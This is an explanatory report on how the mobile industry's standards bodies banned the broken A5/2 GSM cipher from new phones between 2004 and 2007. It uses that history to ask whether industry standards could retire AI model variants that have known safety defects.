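# The ban on the A5/2 cipher in new phones, and whether industry standards could retire AI models with known safety defects

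## GSM ciphers, the bodies that govern them, and AI model variants

A5/2 is an encryption algorithm, or cipher, for GSM (Global System for Mobile communications), the second-generation standard for digital mobile phones. It was the weaker of the two original GSM ciphers and existed because of export controls. For years the standard required phones to include it. In 2003, cryptographers published a serious attack on A5/2, and between 2004 and 2007 the bodies that write the industry's specifications removed the requirement and banned the cipher from new phones.

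AI developers have a similar problem. They release models in many versions, and some turn out to have safety defects that others lack. Whether standards bodies could retire those versions with a comparable rule depends on how the A5/2 ban worked and how closely an AI model resembles a cipher in a phone.

### How a phone and a network settle on a cipher

GSM encrypts a call only on the radio link between the phone and the base station. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the technical specifications for mobile networks and phones, states in its specification of GSM's security functions that this "is not an end-to-end confidentiality service" (3GPP, 2021). Both ends of the radio link need the same cipher, so manufacturers build it into handsets and base station equipment, according to *Security algorithms*, a page by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association.

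The SIM card and the subscriber's operator each hold a copy of a secret key. To authenticate a phone, the network sends it a random number. Each side combines that number with the secret key to compute a session key, so the session key is never sent over the air. The cipher expands the session key into a long stream of bits. The phone adds this stream to the digitised speech bit by bit, and the base station generates the same stream to remove it.

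"A5" is the name of this job, and the specification allows for up to seven algorithms to do it. When a phone requests a connection, it sends the network a list of the ones it supports. The network compares the list with its own capabilities and preferences and picks an algorithm that both support. If there is none, the network either drops the connection or, where the operator permits it, continues without encryption. The phone influences the choice only through its list, and no network can select a cipher missing from that list. A rule about which ciphers phones contain could therefore end the use of A5/2.

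The table sets 3GPP's rules for phones beside the advice in GSMA's *Security Algorithm Deployment Guidance* (2022), a non-binding document.

| Cipher | What it is | Rule for phones (3GPP) | Advice (GSMA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5/0 | No encryption | Mandatory | Prohibit in networks, with a few exceptions |
| A5/1 | The original GSM cipher | Mandatory | Keep for old equipment; prefer A5/3 or A5/4 |
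| A5/2 | A variant made to satisfy export controls | Prohibited | Do not activate in networks or enable in phones |
| A5/3 | A later cipher with a 64-bit key | Mandatory | Rank above A5/1 |
| A5/4 | A5/3 with a 128-bit key | Mandatory | Rank above A5/1 and A5/3 |

Every phone must have A5/1, which GSMA rates a "low security offering", because older networks depend on it. The industry therefore banned only some weak ciphers, drawing the line between A5/1 and A5/2. A phone must also be able to work with no encryption at all, yet it may not contain A5/2, because a broken cipher can do harm beyond its own calls. 3GPP's security group warned in *LS on removal of A5/2 from handsets* (2004), a formal letter between working groups, that the attack could expose a key used with one of the stronger ciphers. Leaving A5/2 in phones and asking operators not to use it would not have removed that danger.

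### Why GSM had a weaker cipher

The operators' association approved A5/1 in 1988–89 for its members at the time. Interest in GSM then spread to many more countries, which risked conflict with national restrictions on exporting products that contain encryption. According to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute's *Report on the specification and evaluation of the GSM cipher algorithm A5/2* (1996), the association decided on a second cipher to avoid this problem.

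Its policy of March 1993 determined which cipher operators could use based on their country's export status. Operators could use A5/1 if their country belonged to CEPT, the European conference of postal and telecommunications administrations, or was a full member of CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated export controls. Operators in other countries not under CoCom embargo got A5/2. Most embargoed countries could not have GSM at all, and the few exceptions could have it only with encryption irreversibly disabled.

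ETSI's cipher specialists, the Security Algorithms Group of Experts, started work on A5/2 in November 1992 and delivered the specification on 31 March 1993, on a budget of 15.75 person-months. Two of the group's seven member organisations designed the cipher and the other five evaluated it. It had to protect a call about as well as an ordinary landline, fit into 4,000 transistors, and qualify for export from several European countries. Six national authorities confirmed that it was suitable.

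ETSI's published account does not call the resulting cipher weak. The evaluators reported that their mathematical analysis found no feature that could support a practical eavesdropping attack, and every member of the group said it was satisfied. The group did not publish its evaluation report, and the association released the cipher's specification only under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders had no official text to check.

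The policy restricted base stations much more than phones. An operator could install only the cipher its country was entitled to, but phones travel, and the policy's stated aim was to minimise controls on them. Future phones would support A5/1, A5/2 and no encryption (A5/0). According to the 2004 letter, the specifications required A5/0 and A5/1 in phones of GSM's first phase, and A5/2 as well in phones of the second. As a result, many people had phones with A5/2 even though their own operators had no use for it.

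GSM's first specifications allowed only one cipher. During this period, its engineers changed them to allow several, which made the later ban on A5/2 easier. According to ETSI, they did this partly so that the industry could phase out old algorithms and phase in new ones.

### Who writes the rules and who checks the phones

3GPP was formed in 1998 to specify third-generation networks, and it also maintains the GSM specifications. Its partners are seven standards organisations from Europe, Asia and North America, including ETSI. It is not a legal entity. Member companies submit proposals to specialised working groups, and the proposals then go to the quarterly plenary meetings of three Technical Specification Groups. One of these groups, TSG SA (Services and System Aspects), also coordinates the technical work as a whole. Its third working group, SA3, sets the security requirements and, as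 StandICT.eu's *3GPP TSG SA WG3* notes, makes sure the specifications have the cryptographic algorithms they need.

To change a specification, a member submits a change request, which shows the new wording in tracked changes and gives the reason for it. According to 3GPP's *Change Requests*, the responsible working group discusses the request, often through several revisions, and marks it "agreed". The plenary then marks it "approved", and support staff incorporate it into a new version of the specification. For a cipher rule, SA3 proposes the change and TSG SA decides. Both marks mean that nobody sustains an objection, so a company that keeps objecting can hold up a rule. 3GPP's *Technical Specification Group working methods* (2020) also has a procedure for withdrawing functionality, which includes a "diligent assessment".

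3GPP groups its specifications into releases, dated editions that each describe a complete mobile system. Once it freezes a release, it allows only essential corrections and puts new or changed functions in a new release. This gives manufacturers a stable specification to build to, but it also limits any ban. Manufacturers build each phone to one release, and a prohibition that first appears in a later release does not bind that phone.

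GSMA represents mobile operators. It began as the GSM MoU Association, the body that ordered A5/2, and now has more than 750 operators and almost 400 other companies as members. It does not write the phone specification, but it can ask 3GPP to change it and can press its own members to change their networks. The 2004 letter shows this division of work. GSMA's security group had asked for A5/2 to be removed, and 3GPP's SA3 took up the phones but left the base stations to GSMA because they were "an operator issue". In its 2022 guidance, GSMA assumes that the vast majority of operators may never learn of its recommendations and will use their suppliers' default settings. If so, the decisions that matter are those of a fairly small number of equipment makers.

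Certification schemes check whether phones meet the standards. Until the late 1990s, European regulators required phones to pass an approval that covered how they worked with networks. A new directive dropped the requirement, and the industry built its own replacement. In August 1999, nine manufacturers, ten operators and the GSM Association met in London and agreed the principles of the Global Certification Forum, or GCF (Nielsen, 2024, *25 years of GCF*). Its decisions need a majority of operators and a majority of manufacturers, so neither side can impose a test on the other. By the spring of 2024, GCF had certified more than 9,000 devices from 245 manufacturers. Operators set up the other large scheme, PTCRB, in 1997 (PTCRB, *About*). It is run by CTIA Certification, an offshoot of the American wireless industry's trade association. Neither scheme is a regulator, but both matter because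 operators look for certification before they accept a phone.

### Model variants and how they reach people

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted, and the software that computes with them. Developers usually release more than one set. A model variant is one identifiable version, which may be a snapshot with a date in its name, a fine-tuned version (one trained further for a narrower purpose), or a compressed copy that stores the numbers less precisely to run on cheaper hardware. Variants with the same brand name can behave differently, so a safety finding about one may not hold for another.

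A known-deficient variant is one with a publicly documented safety defect that a sibling or successor lacks or has to a smaller degree. The definition is deliberately comparative, like the A5/2 ban, which required manufacturers to drop the worse of two available ciphers. This is much less demanding than requiring a perfect one.

A5/2 was in one respect easier to ban than an AI model variant would be, because it has a single exact specification. ETSI's group supplied twenty-four sets of test data that manufacturers could use to verify their implementations. Every correct implementation computes the same thing and has the same flaw. Anyone who has a model variant's weights, however, can alter them. Doing so creates a derivative, which is no longer the same variant and may keep the defect, lose it or acquire a new one.

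The larger difference lies in where the thing sits. A5/2 was inside the phone, in the customer's pocket. AI models reach people in three ways:

- A served model runs on its developer's own computers, and people use it over the internet. Customers hold no copy. The developer can withdraw a variant from all of them in one step, and can also replace it without their noticing.
- A hosted model runs on the computers of another company, such as a cloud provider, which offers it to its own customers. Withdrawal then needs the host to act as well as the developer.
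- An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone may download, copy and run. After the first downloads the developer has no means of calling the copies back.

The same variant can be available in all three ways at once. The open-weight model is the closest to a cipher in a handset, because the user has the model itself. The comparison is loose, though, because a phone must register with a network to be of much use and the network's operator can refuse it, while a downloaded model can run offline.

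### What a ban on a weak variant needs

Could AI standards bodies ban a model variant known to be deficient, as 3GPP banned A5/2 in new phones? The phone ban depended on six things.

1. There has to be an agreed finding of weakness. Somebody must demonstrate the defect, and the companies that would bear the cost of a ban must accept the demonstration. GSMA's guidance now states flatly that A5/2 "provides no protection at all", a sentence that leaves an operator little to argue with.

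2. Users need a replacement. A5/1 was already in every compliant phone, and 3GPP tells networks to refuse service to a phone without it. A phone that lost A5/2 lost nothing on any network that could run A5/1.

3. Some body must be able to write the rule. In 3GPP the mobile industry had a single author for its specifications, with a security group and a routine for amending the text.

4. A gate has to enforce it, because a specification does not stop anyone from selling a phone. Certification could serve as the gate for handsets, so long as operators cared about the certificate.

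5. Someone must be able to test for compliance. A phone announces its ciphers each time it sets up a connection, which gives a laboratory something definite to look at. GCF took up the development of test cases for the removal of A5/2, and GSMA's security group endorsed the work, according to Osmocom's *Withdrawal of A5/2 algorithim support*, a chronology that an open-source mobile communications project compiled largely from SA3's meeting reports. The user of a served model sees only its answers, which are much poorer evidence of what is running.

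6. There must be a way to clear what is already in use. A prohibition on new phones leaves the old ones in people's pockets until they replace them, and it does not reach the networks at all. In July 2006, Osmocom records, some manufacturers were still reluctant to drop A5/2 because some operators were still using it, and GSMA was still trying to win over operators, mainly in North America.

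## How A5/2 was shown to be broken

Cryptographers publicly broke A5/2 in 1999 and again in 2003. The mobile industry began removing the cipher from phones only after the second break. The 2003 attack was easier to carry out, and it threatened many more people because it reached calls that had never used A5/2.

### The 1999 result

The designs of the GSM ciphers A5/1 and A5/2 were secret, so outsiders first had to work them out. An approximate design of A5/1 leaked in 1994. In 1999 Marc Briceno of the Smartcard Developer Association reconstructed the exact design of both ciphers from a GSM phone. Ian Goldberg, David Wagner and Lucky Green broke A5/2 almost at once, and the result came out at an informal session of Crypto '99, a cryptography conference. McCullagh (1999) reported in *Cell Phone Crypto Penetrated* that Briceno put the time needed to break it at 15 milliseconds. Biryukov, Shamir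 and Wagner (2000) wrote in *Real Time Cryptanalysis of A5/1 on a PC* that the attack showed A5/2 to be "totally insecure".

ETSI's evaluators had reported no such weakness in 1993. In the abstract of an autumn 1999 talk, *Global System for Mobile Communications*, Briceno and Goldberg traced the flaws in GSM's algorithms to a "fundamentally flawed design procedure".

To use the 1999 attack, an eavesdropper had to know something about the unencrypted call beforehand and wait at least six seconds, and the attack failed in about half of cases. Barkan, Biham and Keller, who broke the cipher again four years later, described these limits in *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication*. They considered the 1999 result good evidence that A5/2 was weak but thought an eavesdropper might find the attack difficult to use. Another pair of researchers published a further weakness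 in 2000, but it did not reveal the key.

The industry's public response was dismissive. When asked in December 1999 about a new attack on A5/1, GSMA's fraud and security director, James Moran, told McCullagh that nobody had shown they could intercept a GSM call. Seyfer (1999) reported for the Associated Press, in *Pair Claim Cracking Cellular Code*, that one operator called the A5/1 claim "garbage" and a consortium of operators called it an "academic exercise". Briceno warned that only replacing the handsets would fix the flaws, since the handset does the encrypting.

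In private, the specialists were more concerned. The security groups of 3GPP and ETSI had A5/2 on their agenda when they met in Stockholm in April 2000, according to 3GPP's *SA3/SMG10 report of meeting #11* (2000). But the remedy they pursued was an additional cipher, A5/3, whose design GSMA paid for. The intention was to deploy it "as soon as possible", according to Vodafone Airtouch's draft letter for the same meeting, *Proposed LS on A5/3* (2000). Phones were still required to include A5/2.

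### The 2003 result and the shared key

Elad Barkan, Eli Biham and Nathan Keller, of the Technion in Haifa, presented their attack at Crypto 2003. It needed a few dozen milliseconds of an encrypted call and no knowledge of what the callers were saying. In their simulations, a personal computer found the session key in less than a second. When someone on a cryptography mailing list suggested that Green had worked this out years before, Green's former co-author Wagner (2003) disagreed in *Re: Code breakers crack GSM cellphone encryption*, calling the research new and "outstanding".

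Wagner singled out the speed and ease of the attack on A5/2, and a finding about the session key that put every other GSM cipher at risk.

Given the same random number from the network, a GSM phone computes the same session key whether it is about to use A5/1, A5/2 or A5/3. Anyone who could get a phone to use A5/2, even briefly, could therefore recover a key that would also decrypt calls made under the stronger ciphers, including A5/3, without having to break those ciphers. GPRS, the mobile data service on GSM networks, had the same problem because it derived its keys in the same way.

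According to Barkan and colleagues, an attacker could do more than listen in, and could take over a call in progress, alter text messages or make calls at the victim's expense. An eavesdropper could also record a strongly encrypted conversation and then obtain the key, possibly years later.

The attacks worked on any phone that supported A5/2, even if the subscriber's operator had never installed the cipher. Because phones used the same key for A5/2 and their other ciphers, the weakness of A5/2 was a defect of the whole phone, though until 2003 it had seemed to concern only the operators using it.

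This could be dealt with by changing how phones derived their keys or by removing A5/2. Barkan and colleagues suggested making the keys for A5/3 unrelated to those for the older ciphers. Rose, an engineer at the chip maker Qualcomm, proposed removing A5/2 on SA3's mailing list in September 2003, a day after the paper became available online. Rose (2003) wrote in *A precis of the new attacks against GSM encryption* that A5/2 "has to come out of new handsets", and also wanted networks to set a new key for every new service.

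A joint group from GSMA and SA3 considered several technical repairs, including one that would have used spare bits of the random number to control the choice of cipher, but chose to remove A5/2 from phones instead. The repairs would have required changes to both phones and networks, which the group expected to take considerably longer, according to GSMA's *A5/2 withdrawal from handsets* (2004), which proposed the ban.

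### Why the second result led to a ban

At first GSMA reacted much as it had in 1999. In a statement quoted in The Register's *Israeli boffins crack GSM code* (2003), it said the new attack went further than earlier papers but was "nothing new or surprising", and that its practical implications were "limited". It added that an upgrade available since July 2002 dealt with the weakness. Biham replied that the new system was vulnerable too. He was right, because the ciphers shared a key, so adding a better one could not protect a phone that still contained A5/2.

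Eight months later, GSMA described the consequences as "most serious for the industry", though it cited no interception of a real call in the meantime. It still considered the attack complex and expensive, but judged it feasible and warned that equipment to exploit it could emerge. Moran had offered the lack of a demonstration as reassurance in 1999, but by 2004 the association was prepared to act without one.

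The greater ease of the attack explains part of this change, but probably not all of it. The 2003 result also gave operators a financial stake, because fraud and faulty bills cost them money, while eavesdropping harms subscribers. GSMA listed fraud first among the dangers, followed by threats to billing integrity and then eavesdropping. Because of the shared key, operators that used A5/1 were now at risk too.

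The operators that depended on A5/2 had little voice in the standards bodies. SA3's report of its November 2004 discussion of the phase-out, quoted by Osmocom, recorded that the effect on operators with only A5/2 was unknown because they did not take part in the standards work. There was also no agreement on how many operators used A5/2. In a May 2004 paper, GSMA stated that the majority of the world's GSM operators did. 3GPP's reply that month repeated much of the paper almost word for word but changed "the majority of" to "some". Estimates of customer use also differed. Biryukov and colleagues had put A5/2 at 100 million users in 2000, against 130 million for A5/1, while Green believed that A5/2 carried most of the world's GSM voice traffic, according to a message quoted by Gilmore (1999) in *Re: cracking GSM A5/1*.

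Those operators also needed another cipher to switch to. Export controls had kept A5/1 from them, and A5/3 did not exist in 1999, so a ban then would have left many of them with no encryption. By May 2004, GSMA had concluded talks that allowed it to offer them A5/1. It could then present the change as a minor software upgrade for networks and propose the end of 2005 as the deadline for phones.

The sources do not show how much each of these changes contributed. The shared key best explains why the industry wanted A5/2 gone, since GSMA's one-sentence summary of its proposal is about the danger of someone deriving the key. The export agreement explains why GSMA could ask for removal when it did. In 1999, the publication of a serious weakness had not been enough to get the cipher removed.

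### The weakness of the replacement

As a further argument for the switch, GSMA said in its paper that operators worldwide would be able to deploy A5/1 and that there were "no published attacks" on it. Attacks on A5/1 had already been published.

Jovan Golić had published an attack on the leaked version of A5/1 at the Eurocrypt conference in 1997, but it was too demanding for the computers of the time. In April 2000, Biryukov and colleagues presented a much more practical attack. A single PC could find the key in about a second from two minutes of the cipher's output, or in several minutes from two seconds of output. Both versions relied on a very large one-off computation, which the researchers had tested by sampling but had not run in full. They made no claims about the security of working networks, but they thanked "the GSM organization" for confirming that their description of the secret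 cipher was correct.

The industry's security specialists had followed this research as it happened. Minutes from early 2000 in 3GPP's archive include an item headed "Gossip about Algorithms", which notes that a new version of Shamir's paper would reduce the material needed for an attack to a few seconds. 3GPP's *Report to SMG Plenary* (2000) states that "Attacks on A5/1 have recently been published" and gives this, along with the cipher's short effective key, as a reason to develop A5/3. GSMA's security group had helped to run the working party that reached this conclusion.

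The paper that prompted the ban also contained an attack on A5/1. Barkan and colleagues estimated that it would require about five minutes of intercepted calls, 4.4 terabytes of disk space and a year of preparation on 140 PCs. In the summary sent to SA3's mailing list, Rose wrote that this attack would have been "very scary" if it had been published alone. SA3 left the A5/1 claim out of its May 2004 reply to GSMA without giving a reason.

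GSMA could have made a sound case without that claim. An attacker could break A5/2 in under a second using a fraction of a second of an intercepted call, while breaking A5/1 still required long and costly preparation. Moving from A5/2 to A5/1 made eavesdropping harder and removed the easiest way to get the shared key. But operators who believed GSMA's claim had less reason to move quickly to A5/3.

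Osmocom records that in May 2007, five years after A5/3 was published, GSMA's security group was "gravely concerned" to find virtually no support for it. If A5/1 were broken, the industry would have no widely deployed backup. Two months later, SA3 heard that A5/1 was "not breakable for the moment". By February 2008, researchers had announced an attack on it that took 30 minutes on about $1,000 of hardware. Schneier (2008), in *Cryptanalysis of A5/1*, cited the attack as an example of the rule that attacks only ever improve.

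In 2009 GSMA acknowledged that academics had published papers on breaking A5/1 but maintained that none had led to a practical attack on live networks. That December the researcher Karsten Nohl announced two terabytes of tables for finding A5/1 keys, and GSMA again called the impact overstated, according to eWeek's *Mobile Phone Encryption Crack Downplayed by GSMA*. At a later hacker congress, two researchers gave the demonstration that Moran had found missing in 1999, showing how to eavesdrop on encrypted GSM calls from start to finish with cheap equipment, as Borland reported in *Breaking GSM Security With a $15 Phone*.

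Phones also still used the same key for different ciphers after the ban. *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm in GSM*, an Osmocom chronology compiled by laforge, points out that the industry introduced A5/3 without changing how phones derived their keys. Weaknesses in A5/1 could therefore expose calls encrypted with A5/3, just as weaknesses in A5/2 had once exposed calls encrypted with A5/1. Barkan and colleagues had already noted in 2003 that their attacks would work through any weak cipher a phone supported, including A5/1, though with more difficulty.

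The ban removed the weakest cipher, A5/2, but left the next weakest, A5/1, in place. In 2022, GSMA advised keeping A5/1 active for old equipment, and its *Security Algorithm Deployment Guidelines* (2026) retain that advice.

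## How the ban was written into the specifications, 2004 to 2007

3GPP banned A5/2 in two stages. In December 2004 it banned the cipher from phones built to Release 6, the edition of the specifications it was then finishing. In September 2007 it extended the ban to phones built to three earlier editions, Releases 99, 4 and 5. The security group SA3 had agreed the wording of this second ban in July 2007, two months before the plenary approved it. Accounts of the ban often give only the July date, and Osmocom's chronology treats it as the final step.

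The table follows the two sets of rules through the change-request database kept by 3GPP.

| Plenary | Releases 99, 4 and 5 | Release 6 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | No change | A5/2 prohibited; A5/1 and A5/3 mandatory |
| March 2006 | Recommendation not to support A5/2 in new phones | No change to the ban |
| June 2006 | Clarification of the cipher rules | Correction and clarification of the cipher rules |
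| December 2006 | Proposed ban on A5/2 rejected | No change to the ban |
| September 2007 | A5/2 prohibited | No change to the ban |
| December 2007 | A5/3 recommended; non-standard ciphers prohibited | New ciphers allowed in future releases |

### GSMA's proposal and the rival repairs

The process began in May 2004, when Charles Brookson, the chairman of GSMA's security group, brought a position paper to an SA3 meeting in Beijing. GSMA wanted A5/2 out of phones and base stations by the end of 2005. It wrote that success depended on a replacement cipher, operators willing to upgrade their base stations, and a supply of phones without A5/2.

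GSMA's list of tasks marked the export permission for A5/1, the replacement cipher, as "Completed", without naming the governments that had agreed. But according to 3GPP's *Draft report of SA3#33* (2004), Brookson told the meeting only that GSMA had indications that the export of A5/1 "was being eased". The minute-taker may have softened his words, but the two versions leave it unclear whether every operator that needed A5/1 could already get it.

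GSMA relied on assumptions for the other two conditions. It assumed that base station makers would not object, because they already sold equipment with A5/1, and that phone manufacturers would have no difficulty, because removing a cipher from a phone is a software change. GSMA had asked suppliers for their views and called the answers critical, but it reported none in the paper. It was wrong about the phone manufacturers, because some of their customers still wanted A5/2 even though it was easy enough to remove.

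Several companies brought technical fixes to the same meeting. Orange and Nokia favoured "special RAND", the scheme that would have used the random number to control the choice of cipher. Vodafone preferred an authenticated cipher command, in which the network would attach a short cryptographic code to the message that starts encryption so that the phone could detect a forgery. Vodafone had looked for a way to do this without changing base stations but found none.

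These companies disagreed about the repair but agreed that A5/2 should be removed. Ericsson compared the proposals and concluded that 3GPP should remove A5/2 in the long term whichever one it adopted. Vodafone argued that removing the cipher would give 3GPP time to standardise a more thorough solution. SA3 recorded "general support" for removal "in the medium/long-term", a looser commitment than GSMA's deadline of about nineteen months. SA3 left the deadline out when it wrote to other working groups that week.

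SA3 then repeatedly put off the repairs. In July 2004, according to 3GPP's *Draft Report of meeting #34* (2004), Orange and Nokia pressed for special RAND, while Vodafone, Qualcomm and Ericsson preferred the authenticated command. Siemens asked for more time. Nokia objected that the group had already discussed the matter long enough, but SA3 postponed the decision to Release 7. In November it postponed a proposal from Orange and Nokia to use separate keys for different ciphers, and it ran out of time to discuss a related one from Orange.

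Later in 2004, GSMA's roaming group asked operators about the proposed improvements to GSM security. The operators' estimates of the time needed averaged about three years, according to 3GPP's *Draft Report of SA3 meeting #36* (2005).

### Finding the rule to change

Other groups maintained the documents that listed what a phone must contain, so in May 2004 SA3 wrote to ask four of them to remove the requirement for A5/2 from Release 6 and to make A5/1, A5/3 and the unencrypted mode mandatory. Brookson was both the contact for this letter and the chairman behind GSMA's proposal, which may explain why SA3 repeated so much of GSMA's wording.

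Two of the groups replied, and neither took on the task. SA1, which handled service requirements, answered in 3GPP's *LS on removal of A5/2 algorithm in Release 6 MEs* (2004) that choosing ciphers was outside its scope. T2, which dealt with terminals, found no mention of A5/2 in its documents and suggested in 3GPP's *LS on Removal of A5/2 Algorithm from Specifications* (2004) that SA3 look elsewhere. T2 also complained that SA3 had been vague about Releases 99, 4 and 5. SA3 had specified the ciphers required in the earliest phones and in Release 6 phones, but had said nothing definite about the releases in between, which would occupy 3GPP until 2007.

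The groups also disagreed about where the existing rule was. SA3 believed it was in the Release 99 edition of GSM 02.07, an old document on phone features that 3GPP had not carried over into its newer releases. SA1 thought that GSM 02.07 governed phones only up to Release 98. It wrote that from Release 99 onwards, a general clause in another document required phones to support whatever algorithms encryption needed, without naming any. SA1 concluded that SA3 was already free to set the Release 6 rule itself.

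SA3's own specification required networks to refuse service to a phone that lacked the ciphers required by GSM 02.07. Read literally, this rule might have forced a network to turn away a phone for not containing A5/2. In its letter, SA3 also warned that unless a current document listed the ciphers, phones might be unable to agree on one with a network.

In its reply, SA1 required that the change not weaken current security, and said it did not think any change was appropriate for the oldest editions, from Phase 1 to Release 98. It gave no reason for excluding them. In the specification where 3GPP eventually placed the ban, it never applied the ban to editions earlier than Release 99.

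SA3's chairman told the June 2004 plenary in Seoul about the plan to remove A5/2, and nobody commented. No other group was willing to write the rule, so SA3 added a clause on ciphers to TS 43.020, which it already controlled.

### The Release 6 prohibition

Siemens wrote the first draft of the change. In the version it filed in November, it explained that phones would no longer have to contain A5/2, and that if the plenary did not approve the change, it would remain unclear whether phones should support the cipher (3GPP, 2004). Vodafone submitted a revision with a more serious warning that attacks exploiting A5/2 would otherwise persist in Release 6 phones (3GPP, 2004).

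SA3 chose to prohibit A5/2 rather than make it optional. If it had become optional, a manufacturer could have kept it for customers who asked, and every phone that contained it would have remained open to attack. The clause in 3GPP's *Clarifying the support of algorithms within mobile stations* (2004) reads: "It is prohibited to implement A5/2 in mobile stations." It also requires A5/1, A5/3 and the unencrypted mode, and forbids any other A5 algorithm.

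At the start of SA3's November meeting, its chairman warned that changes to Release 6 would be much harder to get through after the December plenary. SA3 sent the ban to that plenary, in Athens, under the same cover sheet as an unrelated change about encrypting group calls (3GPP's *2 CRs to 43.020 (Rel-6)*, 2004). The plenary approved both. 3GPP's *Report for TSG SA meeting #26* records the decision in one line, among dozens of other approvals, and mentions no debate.

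The ban took the form of a fairly ordinary amendment. SA3 needed seven months to get from GSMA's proposal to the plenary's approval, including the time it spent waiting for other groups to decline the work. Because plenaries were quarterly, SA3 could not have finished much sooner.

SA3 forbade every A5 algorithm except the ones it named, hoping to prevent manufacturers from adding undefined ciphers that might open new routes of attack. But the clause also left no room for better ciphers, so in December 2007 the plenary had to amend Releases 6 and 7 to allow new A5 algorithms in future releases. It introduced A5/4 in Release 9 two years later. The 2004 change request also made GEA-1, an early cipher for mobile data, mandatory in Release 6 phones, but 3GPP banned GEA-1 as well in 2013.

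### Why the ban did not reach older releases

Each phone follows the rules of a single release, so the Release 6 clause did not apply to phones built to Release 99 or Release 5, no matter when they were made or sold. A manufacturer could therefore have launched a new Release 99 phone with A5/2 in 2005 or 2006 without breaking any 3GPP prohibition.

By 2007 the Release 6 clause seems to have had little effect on phones in use. It required A5/3 as well as forbidding A5/2, so any phone that complied would have supported A5/3. In May 2007 GSMA's security group found virtually no support for A5/3 in handsets or networks. Either few Release 6 phones had reached the market or many of them did not comply with the clause.

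To cover the other phones, 3GPP had to change each older release separately. The rules for Release 99 were in GSM document 03.20, while Releases 4 and 5 each had their own edition of TS 43.020. All these editions were frozen, and Release 99 had been frozen since December 1999, according to 3GPP's version history. 3GPP allows only essential corrections to a frozen release, so SA3 could not present the ban as a new policy for those phones. It had classified the Release 6 ban as a functional modification, but it filed the later changes to Release 99 as corrections, with matching entries for Releases 4 and 5.

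3GPP did not change the A5/2 rules for the older releases until March 2006, fifteen months after the Athens plenary and after GSMA's deadline had passed. Even then, it only recommended that manufacturers leave A5/2 out of new phones, so a manufacturer whose customer insisted on the cipher could not cite a rule against it.

In June 2006 the plenary approved clarifications to the cipher rules in all the affected releases. It also removed Release 5's reference to GSM 02.07, the old document that had caused a lot of confusion in 2004.

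### The resistance and GSMA's answer

In July 2006 SA3 heard that the recommendation was not enough because some manufacturers still had customers that used A5/2. The operators that GSMA was trying to persuade were "mainly from North America", according to the meeting report quoted by Osmocom.

This resistance is hard to explain by export controls, the original reason for A5/2, because American operators should always have had access to A5/1, as laforge points out in his history of the withdrawal. He also names PTCRB, the certification scheme that North American operators set up, as one of the biggest obstacles. The meeting reports quoted in Osmocom's chronology mention only the operators, without naming them or giving their reasons. The evidence therefore supports resistance from some North American operators more strongly than any explanation of their motives.

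Later that month, on 25 July, GSMA met representatives of the phone manufacturers in London. Those present pledged to support withdrawing A5/2 by the end of 2006, a year after GSMA's original deadline. GSMA then made its case in a statement to SA3 dated September 2006, which Osmocom reproduces in part.

GSMA was concerned that operators would keep demanding A5/2 in phones because they had not upgraded their networks. It accepted that new phones without A5/2 could not encrypt calls on networks that offered no other cipher. But it argued that A5/2 gave no more protection than the unencrypted mode, and that such networks would do better to run without encryption than to use it. It concluded that operators had "no valid reason" to insist on A5/2, even if their own networks used it.

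New phones without A5/2 would still work on networks that used it. Those networks had always needed to let first-phase phones, which also lacked the cipher, connect without encryption, and the new phones would connect the same way.

GSMA slightly overstated the weakness of A5/2. An eavesdropper still had to break it, whereas anyone with a suitable receiver could follow an unencrypted call. But GSMA's conclusion was sound on balance. Removing A5/2 from phones took away this small protection only on networks that had not upgraded. It also made the same phones considerably safer on any network with A5/1, because all the ciphers used the same key and keeping A5/2 exposed calls under the stronger ones too.

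GSMA was less careful about the subscribers who would lose their encryption. Some phones display a warning when a call is unencrypted, and people at the time worried that this would alarm customers. GSMA noted that operators could turn the warning off through a setting on the SIM. Osmocom commented that some GSMA members were apparently "too lazy" to upgrade their networks and preferred to show customers that their calls were unencrypted. GSMA could defend running without encryption as a temporary measure, but an operator that also disabled the warning would have removed one of the few ways for customers to notice the lack of encryption and complain.

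### The rejection of December 2006

Once it had the manufacturers' pledge, SA3 tried to turn the recommendation into a ban. In autumn 2006 it agreed three change requests from Vodafone, covering Releases 99, 4 and 5 and entitled "A5/2 removal from new MS" (mobile station, or phone). The plenary rejected all three in December, the month the pledge fell due.

3GPP gives no reason for the rejection in its change-request database, and Osmocom's chronology does not mention it. However, the database entries for the Release 99 and Release 4 requests refer to another change that the same plenary approved. In that change, 3GPP's support staff corrected a mistake they had made when incorporating the June clarifications into those two releases. Vodafone had based its requests on the faulty text, so the plenary may have turned them down partly for editorial reasons.

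This explanation is incomplete. Release 5 had no such correction, although its request could have failed only because the three requests came as a package. A drafting problem also did not have to cause a long delay. SA3 could have submitted corrected requests to the next plenary, in March 2007, but it did not agree on new ones until July.

Alternatively, a company may have objected on behalf of operators that still relied on A5/2. 3GPP aims for consensus, so one determined company might have delayed the change, though it could not have been sure of blocking it. In December 2004 the same plenary had settled a question about audio formats despite a registered objection from the operator TIM, according to 3GPP's records. The timing fits, since SA3 heard in February 2007 that work to remove A5/2 from phones and networks was still under way, and that the first step appeared to be convincing operators.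 But neither the database nor the chronology names any company that opposed the ban at the plenary, and the cause of the rejection remains unknown.

By July 2007 GSMA had told SA3 that it had issued a closure report on the withdrawal, that operators were making very good progress in changing to A5/1, and that phones without A5/2 were starting to appear. Test programmes had also changed to allow for them. SA3 agreed a new set of change requests for the same three releases, this time with "Prohibiting A5/2 in mobile stations" in the title. The September plenary revised the text and approved it. 3GPP published the amended Release 99 specification on 27 September.

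For Release 6, 3GPP wrote the ban first, and the industry then had to build phones that complied. For the older releases, whose phones were already in production, 3GPP prohibited A5/2 only after operators had begun to switch away from it and phones without the cipher had begun to appear. The second ban confirmed a change already under way, but it also bound any manufacturer that had not yet made the change.

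3GPP was similarly cautious with the older releases in December 2007. It explicitly prohibited non-standard A5 algorithms in them but only recommended A5/3, which was mandatory in Release 6. 3GPP was apparently willing to require manufacturers to remove a cipher from an existing design, but not to add one.

### Whether the delay was negligent

Osmocom's compilers call four years of incident response "completely unacceptable". They think the security groups did what they could, and blame operators and manufacturers for having no intention of responding in time. Laforge counts eight years of delay, starting from the 1999 attack, and accuses the industry of showing no interest in fixing serious holes.

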